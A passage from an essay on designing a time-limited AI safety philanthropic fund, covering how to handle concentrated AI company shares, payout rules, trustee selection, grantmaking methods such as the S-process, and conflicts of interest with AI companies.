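The single share would need an average return of about 23% a year to match the diversified portfolio's compound growth.

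On average, the share still does very well, growing from $600 million to $1.56 billion over ten years in the coin-flip version. But almost 60% of that average comes from the 5% or so of cases with at least eight good years out of ten. The fund has a 38% chance of ending with more than it started with, and the same chance of ending with $78 million or less. This founder has only one such fund, and so can't rely on the average as a donor with a thousand of them could.

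Annual volatility of 60% means typical daily moves of just under 4%. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading and rose 15.9% on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). New listings are usually more volatile than older ones, so 60% seems a fair guess for a longer period.

### How much of one share to keep

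Extra return rises in proportion to the size of a holding, but volatility drag rises with its square. Beyond some point, adding more of the share slows the fund's growth. The standard formula for the best holding is

f = (μ − s) / (γσ²)

where f is the share of the fund to hold in the risky asset, s is the return on a safe asset and γ (gamma) measures how much the fund dislikes swings. A γ of 1 gives the fastest compound growth, with some frightening losses on the way. A cautious endowment might use 3 or 4.

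| Attitude to risk | Most to hold in the AI share | In dollars, for a $935m fund |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 22% | $208m |
| γ = 2 | 11% | $104m |
| γ = 3 | 7% | $69m |
| γ = 4 | 6% | $52m |

These figures are based on an assumed 2% return on safe assets after inflation. With 44% in the share and the rest in safe assets, the fund would grow no faster than if it held only safe assets. The example fund, with 64% in the share, would shrink slightly each year even if it made no grants.

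The table overstates how much of the AI share the fund should hold, because it compares the share only with safe assets. The trustees can also buy a diversified portfolio, and the AI share tends to rise and fall with it. If the share moves 1.5% for every 1% move in the wider market, most of its extra return is available from owning more of the market, and only about 2 percentage points are specific to the company. The best separate holding for a fund with γ = 3 then drops to about 2%, or $20 million. Trustees who would rather not debate a holding of that size could reasonably sell all of their AI shares.

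The David and Lucile Packard Foundation kept most of its wealth in shares of Hewlett-Packard and its spin-off Agilent. Its assets fell from about $13 billion in 1999 to under $5 billion by the end of 2002, and it had to cut both grants and staff. American law doesn't reliably prevent such concentrated holdings. Private foundations face a tax on buying investments so risky that they endanger the charity's purpose, but the tax doesn't apply to donated assets. State law generally expects trustees to diversify unless the trust document exempts them, so the founder shouldn't include that exemption.

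Employees of successful companies find it hard to part with their shares. According to *Most donors get risk wrong*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's staff had a chance to sell in April 2026 and kept so many shares that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. The company's value then rose to $965 billion. The post still advises large donors to take less risk with their wealth and more with their grants. That seems right, since one good outcome is weak evidence about a bet with 60% volatility.

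### Selling the $600 million

Selling gradually leaves the fund exposed for longer. The next table assumes that the trustees sell equal amounts throughout each period and would otherwise hold the diversified portfolio.

| Length of the sale | Typical swing in total proceeds | Extra return expected from holding the shares longer |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $41m | $0.5m |
| Three months | $104m | $3m |
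| One year | $208m | $12m |
| Three years | $360m | $36m |

A thinly traded token has to be sold slowly because a fast sale would sharply lower its price. Shares in a leading AI company don't have this problem. Anthropic sold $93.5 billion of stock in its offering, 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and $600 million is less than 1% of that.

The plan for the example fund could be:

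- Trustees with no ties to the company make the decision, and the founder takes no part in it.
- They sell $60 million of shares on each of ten trading days, through at least two brokers.
- They set no minimum price. A minimum would stop the sale during a crash, when the fund most needs to get out.
- Until the sale is finished, they budget as if the shares were worth half the market price.

If the founder still works at the company, the trustees also need protection against accusations of insider trading. US securities rule 10b5-1 protects sellers who schedule their sales before they learn any inside information. For sellers who aren't directors or officers, the first sale must come at least 30 days after they adopt the schedule. The founder should therefore give the cash first, so the trustees can hire a lawyer and prepare the schedule before the shares arrive.

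A lock-up would be worse. If the fund couldn't sell until the middle of May 2027, the value of its shares would typically rise or fall by about $240 million before then. Lock-up agreements usually forbid hedging, so the trustees couldn't buy options to insure against a fall and could only keep their early commitments small.

### How closely AI safety money follows AI share prices

Many of the field's other donors hold AI shares, so their fortunes don't rise and fall independently. This weakens the argument for the trustees to take more risk, which is that the fund would provide only about a twentieth of the field's money, so its losses would matter little if other donors' fortunes were independent.

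Anthropic's listing clearly shows how quickly the value of shares intended for charity can change. On 19 November, TechCrunch estimated that the company's public benefit fund, its employees' pledges and its matching shares could be worth $156 billion to charity, at about $95 a share. Four days later the price was $87.64, and Canelakes calculated that the same shares were worth $144 billion. Each dollar change in the share price moves the estimate by about $1.6 billion, nearly as much as all the main AI safety funders together expect to give in 2026.

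| Date | Share price | Value of the same commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 | $136bn |
| Early trading, 19 November | about $95 | $156bn |
| Close, 23 November | $87.64 | $144bn |
| Low point that week | $73.85 | $121bn |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $175bn |
| Early December | $119.68 | $197bn |

The last three values apply Canelakes's calculation to prices from AiSeek and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The total rose by more than 60% in under two weeks without any new pledges. The table leaves out the founders' promise, whose value also changes with the share price.

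The company's own fund could grow even faster than its share price. TechCrunch reported that the board could first add to the fund at about $124.50 a share. The price reached $123.18 in early December.

In Asterisk's discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, accepted that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors might hold about $400 billion and spend 10% of it a year. But he called both figures highly uncertain because they depend on "two specific and potentially volatile companies", and said the range of outcomes was much wider than the usual estimate of $40 billion a year suggests. TNW noted that the annual figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors spent faster. If valuations halved instead, it would be under $20 billion.

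Coefficient gave the same warning in July, when it announced $1 billion for GiveWell and said that much of its expected future funding depends on "some extremely volatile assets" (quoted in the Forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*). In September, Berger told Smith that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how big it would become, since Anthropic's donors are individuals who will decide for themselves. In a footnote to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that he had come to see fast AI progress as the default because it had kept happening, and admitted that this kind of reasoning can lead to bubbles.

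### The case for keeping the shares

Some donors hold AI shares on purpose, a strategy the economist Brigitte Roth Tran named "mission hedging". In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2017) asked how much a foundation should invest in a company whose activities it opposes. Most foundations either sell such shares or ignore the question and invest for the best return, but Roth Tran proposed buying extra. A charity that fights lung cancer might hold more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor, because it would then have the most money in the years when people smoked most.

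In the model, a foundation invests its money, and then a shock changes both the level of the harmful activity and the value of the investments. The foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. If V is the good done by one extra dollar, moving a little money from an ordinary investment to the company's shares changes the expected good by

E[V] × (difference in expected returns) + Cov(V, difference in returns)

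The first term is the ordinary financial comparison. The second is positive if the company does well in futures where a dollar does more good. That is true if each additional unit of the activity does more damage than the last, or if the foundation's work removes a fixed proportion of the harm. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades 5% of smokers to quit helps more people when there are more smokers.

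The argument applies easily to AI. If AI develops faster than expected, AI companies' shares will probably rise sharply, and the need for safety work will grow at the same time. A fund invested heavily in AI shares would then have more money when safety work needs it more.

Suppose the example fund is choosing between the company's shares and a diversified portfolio for the next few years, and three things could happen:

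| Future | Chance | $1 in the company becomes | $1 in the portfolio becomes | Need for safety work | Other donors' money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI races ahead and the company thrives | 40% | $2.50 | $1.30 | 3 | Doubles |
| AI stalls | 40% | $0.20 | $0.85 | 1 | Halves |
| AI races ahead but the company collapses | 20% | $0.20 | $1.30 | 3 | Halves |

Both investments return $1.12 on average, so the financial term is zero and only the covariance matters. If the fund ignores other donors and weights each dollar by need, the company's shares score 3.20 and the portfolio scores 2.68, a 19% advantage for mission hedging.

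Including other donors reverses this result. If, as before, each doubling of the field's money does the same amount of good, an extra dollar is worth the need divided by the total money available. The shares then score 1.90 and the portfolio 3.02. A dollar does by far the most good in the third future, where AI is still advancing but the other donors have lost their money, and the shares are nearly worthless there. Roth Tran's basic model leaves out other donors, which is a fair simplification for many causes but a poor one for AI safety, whose donors are already hedged in this way, intentionally or not.

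The result depends on new AI wealth reaching AI safety. The two investments do about equally well if other donors' money grows by only a third in the first future and shrinks by a sixth in the other two. A founder who thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's money will mostly go to medicine and poverty relief has a better case for holding the shares.

The case for holding the shares is weaker in practice because it could make trustees reluctant to fund work that lowers the share price, and could put off other donors. If a fund with $600 million of a company's shares gave $5 million to a campaign for a safety law, and the share price fell 2% in response, the fund would lose $12 million on its shares and the grant would really cost it $17 million. This could affect even honest trustees, since they have a legal duty to look after the fund's money. Roth Tran's fuller model allows for effects of this sort,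 including the chance of putting off other donors.

The shares don't bring much influence over the company. Roth Tran pointed out that, under the rules at the time, a foundation needed only $2,000 worth of shares to put a proposal to a shareholder vote.

The trustees would also have to sell the hedge at the right time, while AI was advancing quickly and the price was still rising, which is when Anthropic's staff chose not to sell. Lock-ups and insider-trading rules could stop the trustees from selling in the weeks that matter. Even if they sold at the peak, they might have $1.5 billion to spend within a year or two in a field that couldn't hire people that fast.

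Roth Tran's paper concludes that foundations have to judge the strategy case by case, and Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that it is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". A fund that still wanted a hedge would do better with a basket of chip makers, data-centre owners and several AI companies, capped at 10% of its assets. The basket could survive the failure of any one company, and the trustees could sell it at any time. If the basket lost 80% of its value, the example fund would lose about $75 million.

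### What endowments have earned

The fund's planned spending assumes a 5% real return on its diversified investments. Galle calculated the real returns of 21,486 American private foundations from 1985 to 2011. The average was between 9.3% and 10.1% a year, depending on the measure of inflation, and the median was between 4.8% and 5.7%.

Earlier studies had found about 5%, and Congress relied on similar figures to set the legal minimum payout. Galle objected to the best known of them, a series by the consultants Cambridge Associates, because it covered fewer than 50 foundations, mostly in Michigan, which had apparently volunteered. The consultants also subtracted 5% to 6% a year for inflation, while Galle estimated it at 2.5% to 3.3%. Galle concluded that the law could require much more than 5%.

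The median is the better guide for a new fund because Galle weighted foundations by their average assets over the period, which gave extra weight to those that grew by investing well. American shares also did well from 1985 to 2011, despite two crashes. Galle accepts that about half of foundations, mostly small ones, couldn't keep up a 5% payout forever. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations’ Longevity Should Be Valued* (2008), two foundation leaders similarly put the odds of beating inflation with a 5% payout at about even.

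Those leaders also praised the Nobel Foundation for staying true to its donor through a century of change, but his investment instructions nearly ruined it. In his 1895 will, Alfred Nobel told his executors to put his fortune, about 31 million Swedish kronor, into "safe securities". Under its first rules, the foundation took this to mean mainly bonds and secured loans, which paid a fixed number of kronor. Two world wars then made each krona worth far less. The foundation also paid heavy taxes until the Swedish parliament exempted it in 1946.

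The first Nobel Prizes, in 1901, were worth 150,782 kronor each. By 1953 a prize had risen to 175,293 kronor but bought only about a third as much, a loss of roughly 2% a year. That year the government let the foundation buy shares and property. The prize regained its 1901 buying power in 1991, which required growth of almost 3% a year after inflation. The looser rule can't explain the whole recovery, because the foundation's tax exemption and the stock market boom of the 1980s also helped. In 2012, after a decade of spending more than it earned, the foundation cut the prize from 10 million kronor to 8 million. It has since raised it to 11 million.

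Nobel wanted safe investments, and in 1895 government bonds seemed safe. The founder of the example fund could make a similar mistake by naming assets that look safe or promising in 2026. The founder would do better to state the goal of paying for the planned grants after inflation, and to cap any single company at 2% of the fund.

### Payout rules in a bad decade

A payout rule determines how much a market fall reduces grants to the people who depend on them. Galle found that foundations spend slightly less when their home states are in recession, which is when many charities need their money most.

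The simplest rule is to spend 5% of the fund's value at the start of each year. A moving-average rule spends 5% of the fund's average value over three years. Yale University's smoothing rule sets each year's spending at 80% of last year's (adjusted for inflation) plus 20% of what the target rate would give on the endowment's value. Yale's target is 5.25%, but the table uses 5% so that all three rules have the same target rate.

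The table follows a $1 billion fund through a hypothetical decade modeled loosely on 2000 to 2009. All figures are adjusted for inflation, and the fund spends at the start of each year.

| Year | Return | Fixed 5% | Three-year average | Yale's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8% | $50.0m | $50.0m | $50.0m |
| 2 | −10% | $43.7m | $47.9m | $48.7m |
| 3 | −16% | $37.4m | $43.6m | $46.4m |
| 4 | +20% | $29.8m | $36.8m | $43.0m |
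| 5 | +8% | $34.0m | $33.2m | $40.9m |
| 6 | +4% | $34.9m | $32.1m | $39.3m |
| 7 | +12% | $34.5m | $33.5m | $37.9m |
| 8 | +4% | $36.7m | $34.4m | $37.1m |
| 9 | −28% | $36.2m | $34.9m | $36.3m |
| 10 | +18% | $24.8m | $31.8m | $33.6m |
| Total spent | | $362m | $378m | $413m |
| Left at the end | | $555m | $534m | $496m |

The fixed rule forces a 32% cut in year 10, just after the second crash. The worst cut is 16% with the moving average and under 8% with Yale's rule. Yale's rule pays out $51 million more over the decade and leaves the fund $59 million smaller, which would make a third crash more dangerous. Yale limits this danger by keeping its payout between 4% and 6.5% of the endowment. The table omits that limit, which would have reduced the year 4 payout to $38 million. A fund that paid out $50 million every year would have $406 million left.

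For a permanent AI safety fund, Yale's rule with its upper limit looks best. Research groups spend most of their money on salaries and can absorb an 8% cut without firing many people. Other donors are also likely to be cutting at the same time. During a recovery, payouts based on the moving average can fall below the 5% that the law requires of a private foundation, but surpluses from earlier years would usually cover the gap.

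### A payout rule for a fund that closes

The example fund needs a different rule because its main $735 million has to last exactly ten years. The trustees could promise the planned $95 million of grants every year, or they could recalculate each January what the remaining money will support. They could also avoid the stock market by buying inflation-linked US government bonds, with some maturing each year to pay for that year's grants. Those bonds have paid very roughly 2% above inflation in recent years.

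| Approach | If investments return 5% every year | In the bad decade above |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified portfolio, same grants every year | $95m a year | Money runs out in year 7 |
| Diversified portfolio, recalculated each January | $95m a year | $52m in year 4, $27m in year 10 |
| Inflation-linked bonds | $82m a year | $82m a year |

Unlike a perpetual fund, this one doesn't have time to recover from a crash. Even a diversified portfolio would expose it to AI, since a handful of technology companies made up about a third of the value of the main US share index in 2025. The bonds are the better choice for most of the money, and the trustees should hold the $200 million reserve in short-term government debt for the same reason. Holding bonds reduces expected grants by about $13 million a year, but it lets the trustees promise a research group three years of salaries whatever happens to AI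 shares.

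## Choosing who makes the grants

The example fund can make about $82 million of grants a year with most of its money in inflation-linked bonds. Its seven trustees are legally responsible for that money, but they will need other people to find and judge applicants. Most of the trustees will have left before the reserve's final date in 2041.

### How the Fords lost the Ford Foundation

At most large American foundations, the remaining trustees elect a replacement when one leaves, and the founder's family has only as many votes as it has seats.

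Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Its charter allowed spending on "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare", as quoted in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended* by Ford and Walker, a family member and the foundation's then president. Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947, and their bequests made it the largest foundation in the world.

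Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, then gave up control voluntarily. Philanthropy Daily's *Joel Fleishman Muddies the Waters of Philanthropic History* (2018) describes a document he signed in 1948 that left him and his brother Benson with two votes on a board of 16. He told a congressional committee in 1952 that it would hardly be right for one family to decide how to spend such a large sum. He also helped recruit the new trustees and appointed the committee that drafted the foundation's programme.

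By 1973 Henry Ford II regretted giving up family control of the Ford Foundation. "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board," he told an interviewer. The family had been asking the foundation to help the Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit, a favourite cause of his grandfather's, but its president, McGeorge Bundy, had repeatedly refused. The hospital eventually got $100 million, which Bundy called a "terminal" grant. Another trustee felt the family should have had to fight for it, and asked whether any other hospital had received as much.

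Henry Ford II, by then the only family member on the Ford Foundation's 14-member board, resigned in December 1976. He complained in his letter that the staff were turning inward and had forgotten that the foundation was "a creature of capitalism". He also praised its "magnificent record of achievement", but newspapers mostly reported the criticism. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* traces how conservative donors came to treat the resignation as proof that any permanent foundation would drift to the left. John Olin, a chemicals and munitions manufacturer, told his trustees to spend everything within their working lifetimes, and his foundation stopped making grants in 2005.

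Fleishman (2018), in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, replied that nobody can depart from an intent the founders never wrote down. Judging by the documents alone, that is correct. The charter permitted nearly anything and the trustees voted to change direction, so the change was adaptation rather than mission drift.

The Fords' conduct suggests otherwise, though. The elder Henry Ford gave most of his own charitable money to the hospital and to a museum and historical village near Detroit. In 1978 Henry Ford II said he would have liked to split the foundation into three and give a third each to the hospital and the museum (Capital Research Center's *Ford Abandons Detroit*, a critic's account). He could have done that in 1948, when he still controlled the board.

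A board that appoints its own members can move away from its founder's purpose even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose each new trustee has a 90% chance of understanding that purpose as their predecessor did. After five handovers, or forty years of eight-year terms, about 59% of seats would still be held by people who share the founder's understanding. Voting speeds this up, because once four of seven trustees share a different view, they can fill every later vacancy with people who agree with them.

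A board can also move back toward its origins. The Ford trustees elected Henry Ford III, Henry Ford II's grandson, in 2019, though the family had to wait more than forty years for that invitation. The foundation's current president, Heather Gerken, has invoked the report that set its course in 1950, when Henry Ford II chaired the board (*Heather Gerken is Flipping the Script at the Ford Foundation*).

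### Who could decide

| Who decides | What it protects against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The living donor | Managers who follow their own priorities | The donor dies, loses interest or has a change of mind |
| The donor's family | Trustees who never knew the donor | Heirs push their own favourites or fall out with the staff |
| Hired experts | Weak projects and good salesmanship | They share one outlook, and there are too few of them |
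| An outside panel | A staff that has become set in its ways | Panellists go home after the round, and often know the applicants |
| Several funders together | One donor's crash or change of mind | Their fortunes may rise and fall together, and each relies on the others' checks |
| One person with only a veto | Grants outside the purpose | That person can't start anything, and may stop paying attention |

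Galle found that overhead rose and payout fell after the last donor's death, which is some evidence for the first row. The Ford hospital is evidence for both columns of the second row, since the family remembered what the founder cared about and also wanted $100 million for one hospital.

Expert staff are scarce in AI safety. One estimate is that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving had three people investigating technical safety grants, and they had made more than $140 million in grants that year, or about $47 million each. The team had tripled in size over the year and its grants had grown from $40 million, but Coefficient's staff thought the average grant was still about as good. This suggests that the field was short of people to evaluate grants rather than projects to fund.

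An outside panel is quicker to assemble. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* names three reviewers for a $1 million round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000 each. Panels suit small grants like these, but nobody on a temporary panel is responsible for checking two years later what the grants achieved.

Pooling money lets funders share the work of judging applications. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a programme with outside partners that has funded 60 alignment projects, with £27 million of total support. A group of funders working on nuclear weapons chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications and gave them $5.4 million (Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026)). Without pooling, each funder would have had to read hundreds of applications to choose the same projects.

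A veto works best when it covers one narrow question. If the example fund's protector could block any grant, the protector would in effect run the fund, and applicants would start lobbying the protector. If the protector can veto only grants that fall outside the purpose clause, it needs little staff and has few reasons to interfere. But a protector who has approved every grant for eight years may have stopped reading them.

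### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, combines a living donor with an outside panel. Its method is called the S-process (for "simulation"), and the fund has described it in its announcements, including one for a round in the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023)). It works like this:

1. Tallinn chooses a group of recommenders. There were twelve in 2025.
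2. They look through the applications and declare any conflicts of interest.
3. Each recommender draws a value curve for each applicant. The curve records how much good the first dollar would do, how much money the applicant could use before another dollar did no good, and how the value falls in between.
4. Software simulates the result. The recommenders take turns, and on each turn the software gives a small slice of money to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most, after counting what the others have already given.
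5. The recommenders vote on which disagreements to discuss, argue about them, change their curves and run the simulation again. Their inputs are final at the end of the last meeting.
6. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each one directs.
7. He can adjust the final amounts, and can make grants that the process didn't recommend.

Suppose Ana and Ben are recommenders who each have $150,000 to hand out, $50,000 at a time. (An early round used slices of $1,000.) Three applicants want money. The numbers show how much good each recommender thinks the first, second and third $50,000 would do.

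| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A group that audits AI models | 10, 7, 3 | 5, 4, 1 |
| A policy institute | 6, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A lone researcher | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 2 |

Ana starts with the auditors (10) and Ben with the researcher (9). They make the same choices on their second turns (7 and 6). A third slice for the auditors is worth only 3 to Ana, so she gives her last $50,000 to the policy institute (6). Ben gives his last slice to the researcher because he values it at 2 there, against 1 for the auditors.

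The funder can then see what happens if one recommender directs more of the money:

| Ana's and Ben's budgets | Auditors | Policy institute | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 each | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Ana $200,000, Ben $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Ana $100,000, Ben $200,000 | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |

The auditors get at least $100,000 whichever recommender the funder trusts, while the policy institute's grant depends entirely on Ana. A rule that both recommenders had to score an applicant at 4 or more would have funded only the auditors.

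The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everybody finds acceptable. In 2024 it ran a main panel and two smaller ones called Freedom and Fairness. The Freedom panel recommended $352,000 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while the main panel recommended $71,000 and the Fairness panel nothing (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). Recommenders who strongly object to a grant can have an asterisk published next to it. The Charter Cities Institute's $119,000 grant that year had two asterisks.

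This helps protect a fund worried about drift from a board whose members all think alike, but it does little to protect against a bad recommender, because one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a grant made. The funder has to notice the problem and reduce that person's weight.

The method also gives applicants some reason to overstate how much money they could use. By default, the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the most an applicant could use. If the first dollar is worth 10 to a recommender and the money runs out when the next dollar is worth 5, an applicant who credibly asks for $400,000 gets $200,000, and one who credibly asks for $1 million gets $500,000.

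Recommenders can gain by misstating their preferences. If Ana pretended that she valued the auditors' first $50,000 at only 3, she would give her first two slices to the policy institute and her last to the auditors. Ben would then give his own last slice to the auditors. Each applicant would get $100,000, a result worth 28 by Ana's real values, compared with 24 if she had been honest. Recommenders who talk to each other for hours probably don't do this often, but the example fund couldn't count on that with strangers.

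### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, opened a grantmaking process related to the S-process to other donors in the summer of 2026. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) listed about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz for the first round, and $10 million from Tallinn on condition that other funders put in another $10 million.

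Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and funders can rank projects, evaluators or both. When two people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. In the example above, Ana and Ben would each pay $50,000 towards the auditors' first $100,000. That would leave Ana $100,000 for the policy institute and Ben $100,000 for the researcher. Each applicant would get $100,000, a result Ana could otherwise reach only by lying.

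Nobody on the platform can block another funder's grant, so the example fund's trustees would still choose where its money went. This makes it easy for the fund to join without giving up its own rules. Once a round is final, a funder who fails to pay within two months can never take part again.

The pay structure is a weaker point. Evaluators get 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%, with lower fees for large funders. If the seven evaluators Habryka first named directed equal shares of a $20 million round, each would earn about $57,000 for work he estimates will take at least 60 to 80 hours. Paying evaluators properly is sensible, but a percentage gives them a reason to please the funders and no reason to recommend waiting.

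### When a living donor changes course

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, show that a fund's priorities can change while its donors are alive. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and works through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*). Moskovitz has also sat on Open Philanthropy's board.

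In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding many right-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, a movement centred on the website LessWrong. MIRI was among those affected. Moskovitz said this was partly because defending unusual grants used up attention and reputation the couple needed for other causes.

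The donors were deciding how to spend their own money, so this wasn't mission drift, but the effect was the same for an organisation that had hired people because of that money. Coefficient's staff also still believed in some of this work. Coefficient later estimated that the AI safety grants it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety, because there are so many good grants that Good Ventures won't make.

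Coefficient's new name in November 2025 marked a change from serving mainly one couple to pooling money from many donors in funds for particular causes. Smith reported in September that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. If one donor dislikes a grant, another can now fund it, which would have softened the 2024 cuts. But staff who have to raise money may start to prefer grants that are easy to sell to donors.

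Moskovitz has found another way to fund people he no longer funds directly. Two of the first evaluators at Lightcone Commons, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, come from MIRI, and Habryka's organisation runs LessWrong. If Moskovitz delegates money to them, they choose the grants, so he has fewer decisions to defend.

The example fund's founder is just as likely to change their mind, and may also come under pressure from an employer or former colleagues. This is a reason to give the founder a vote but not a majority.

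### Conflicts of interest with AI companies

AI safety grants often pay people to find fault with AI companies. Many of the donors own shares in those companies, and some grantmakers have worked for them or married people who work there.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky took a job there in 2025.

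Other funders also have ties to AI companies. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, and his 2024 grant round included recommended grants of $204,000 to METR and $251,000 to Apollo Research, both of which test AI companies' models. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience grants, and the foundation's board overlaps heavily with the company's.

Judges and applicants also overlap, because the field is small. Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were both recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, and MIRI had received money through the same process the year before.

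Critics argue that donors with Anthropic shares influence the field even when they give no instructions. In this view, applicants guess what these donors would like to hear, so they propose technical research that a company can use and avoid campaigns to pause AI development or punish companies that take risks. Some critics also think that such research mainly makes the companies look respectable. People in the AI industry, by contrast, accuse the same donors of exaggerating the dangers.

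Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and didn't have the personal stakes that others had in the rivalry between the two companies. Coefficient can also point to its policy of giving away its shares in AI start-ups, and Moskovitz to the transfer of his Anthropic stake to a nonprofit. Neither measure addresses conflicts of interest that come from friendships, or from grantmakers who might want a job at Anthropic next year.

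Grant lists are better evidence than assurances, and they show that Tallinn's money did go to people who want to stop AI companies. The 2023 round included $88,900 and $30,000 for two projects with "moratorium" in their titles, and $20,000 for the campaign group PauseAI. These grants totaled $138,900, or 0.7% of the round's $21.3 million. His 2024 round included $31,000 for the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. So work hostile to AI companies wasn't banned, but it got very little money. The lists don't show whether this was because the recommenders disliked such work or because few good applicants applied.

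Three kinds of rule could help, and each leaves a gap.

Every fund should publish its grantmakers' shareholdings, recent jobs and close family ties at AI companies. This takes little effort and lets outsiders give less weight to judgements that may be biased. But disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest, and the conflict in the OpenAI grant remained even though it was disclosed unusually frankly.

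Recusal takes the conflicted person out of the decision. S-process recommenders with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant, but otherwise stay out of the discussion and can't fund the applicant. This works only if someone on the panel without similar ties can judge the work fairly. Recusal could also block amendments to the example fund, which need five votes out of seven. Trustees with a stake in an AI company can't vote on them, so three conflicted trustees would be enough to prevent any change.

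The strongest remedy is for a group that tests a company's models to get most of its budget from people who own none of that company's shares. Such donors are hard to find because the field depends on a few technology fortunes. The example fund can become such a donor by selling its AI shares, although its founder may still personally own shares in the company and have friends there. Long grants also help, because a group with three years of salaries in the bank can risk displeasing its funder.

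### A board for the example fund

The document should fix the board at seven seats and require the same two votes and twelve-month wait to change that number as to change the fund's purpose. Otherwise a friendly majority could do in one meeting what Henry Ford II did in 1948.

| Seats | First holder | Who fills the seat later |
|---|---|---|
| One | The founder, until the end of 2036 | A fourth outside body |
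| Three | People the founder chooses for their knowledge of AI safety | The trustees |
| Three | One each from three outside bodies | The same bodies |

The trustees therefore never choose a majority of the board, and no outside body has more than one seat. Suitable bodies might be an academy of engineering, a law school and a large, well-established charity in another field, none of which may receive grants from the fund. Any of them could refuse the role or cease to exist, as the Boston town offices named by Franklin did, so the document has to name a substitute for each.

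Trustees can serve up to two five-year terms. The first terms vary in length so that no more than two end in the same year. Over the fund's fifteen years, a typical seat would change hands once or twice. At the 90% rate used above, people who share the founder's understanding would still hold at least 81% of the seats, even without the outside bodies. Keeping that share high is one of the larger benefits of closing in 2041.

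Nobody can be a voting trustee while they, their partner or a dependent child works for a leading AI company or directly owns shares in one. This includes the founder, who can attend meetings and speak but not vote until they have sold every such share. Their seat stays empty until then, but they keep the ten-year veto over changes to the purpose.

A trustee who takes a job at an AI company loses their seat on the day they accept the offer. Five of the other six trustees can remove a trustee for hiding a conflict, missing half the meetings in a year or knowingly approving a grant outside the fund's purpose, but only if the protector confirms that it happened. The founder cannot remove anyone, and no trustee can be removed for disagreeing.

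The trustees then divide the $82 million among three sets of people:

- Full-time staff decide about $57 million. Ten grant investigators would handle under $6 million each, compared with $47 million at Coefficient in 2025.
- A panel that changes every year directs about $16 million through the S-process or Lightcone Commons. It gives applicants whom the staff have turned down somewhere else to go.
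- A separate panel directs about $8 million to work that examines the founder's old company. Its members have never worked there, the outside bodies appoint them, and neither the founder nor the staff can overrule them except on whether a grant fits the purpose.

The staff will get job offers from AI companies, and the fund can't do much to stop them leaving. California, where many of them would probably live, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. The fund can require grant investigators to report any job talks with an AI company at once and to hand over every grant that involves that company. When someone leaves for an AI company, a colleague should review the grants they made in their last two years.

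## Watching for drift and enforcing the purpose

The example fund's gift agreement lets a protector read its files and take its trustees to court. Few charities have anyone with these powers. Trustees can spend money outside a charity's purpose for years if the people who notice have no standing to sue and the officials who can sue are busy with other work.

### Who can take a charity to court

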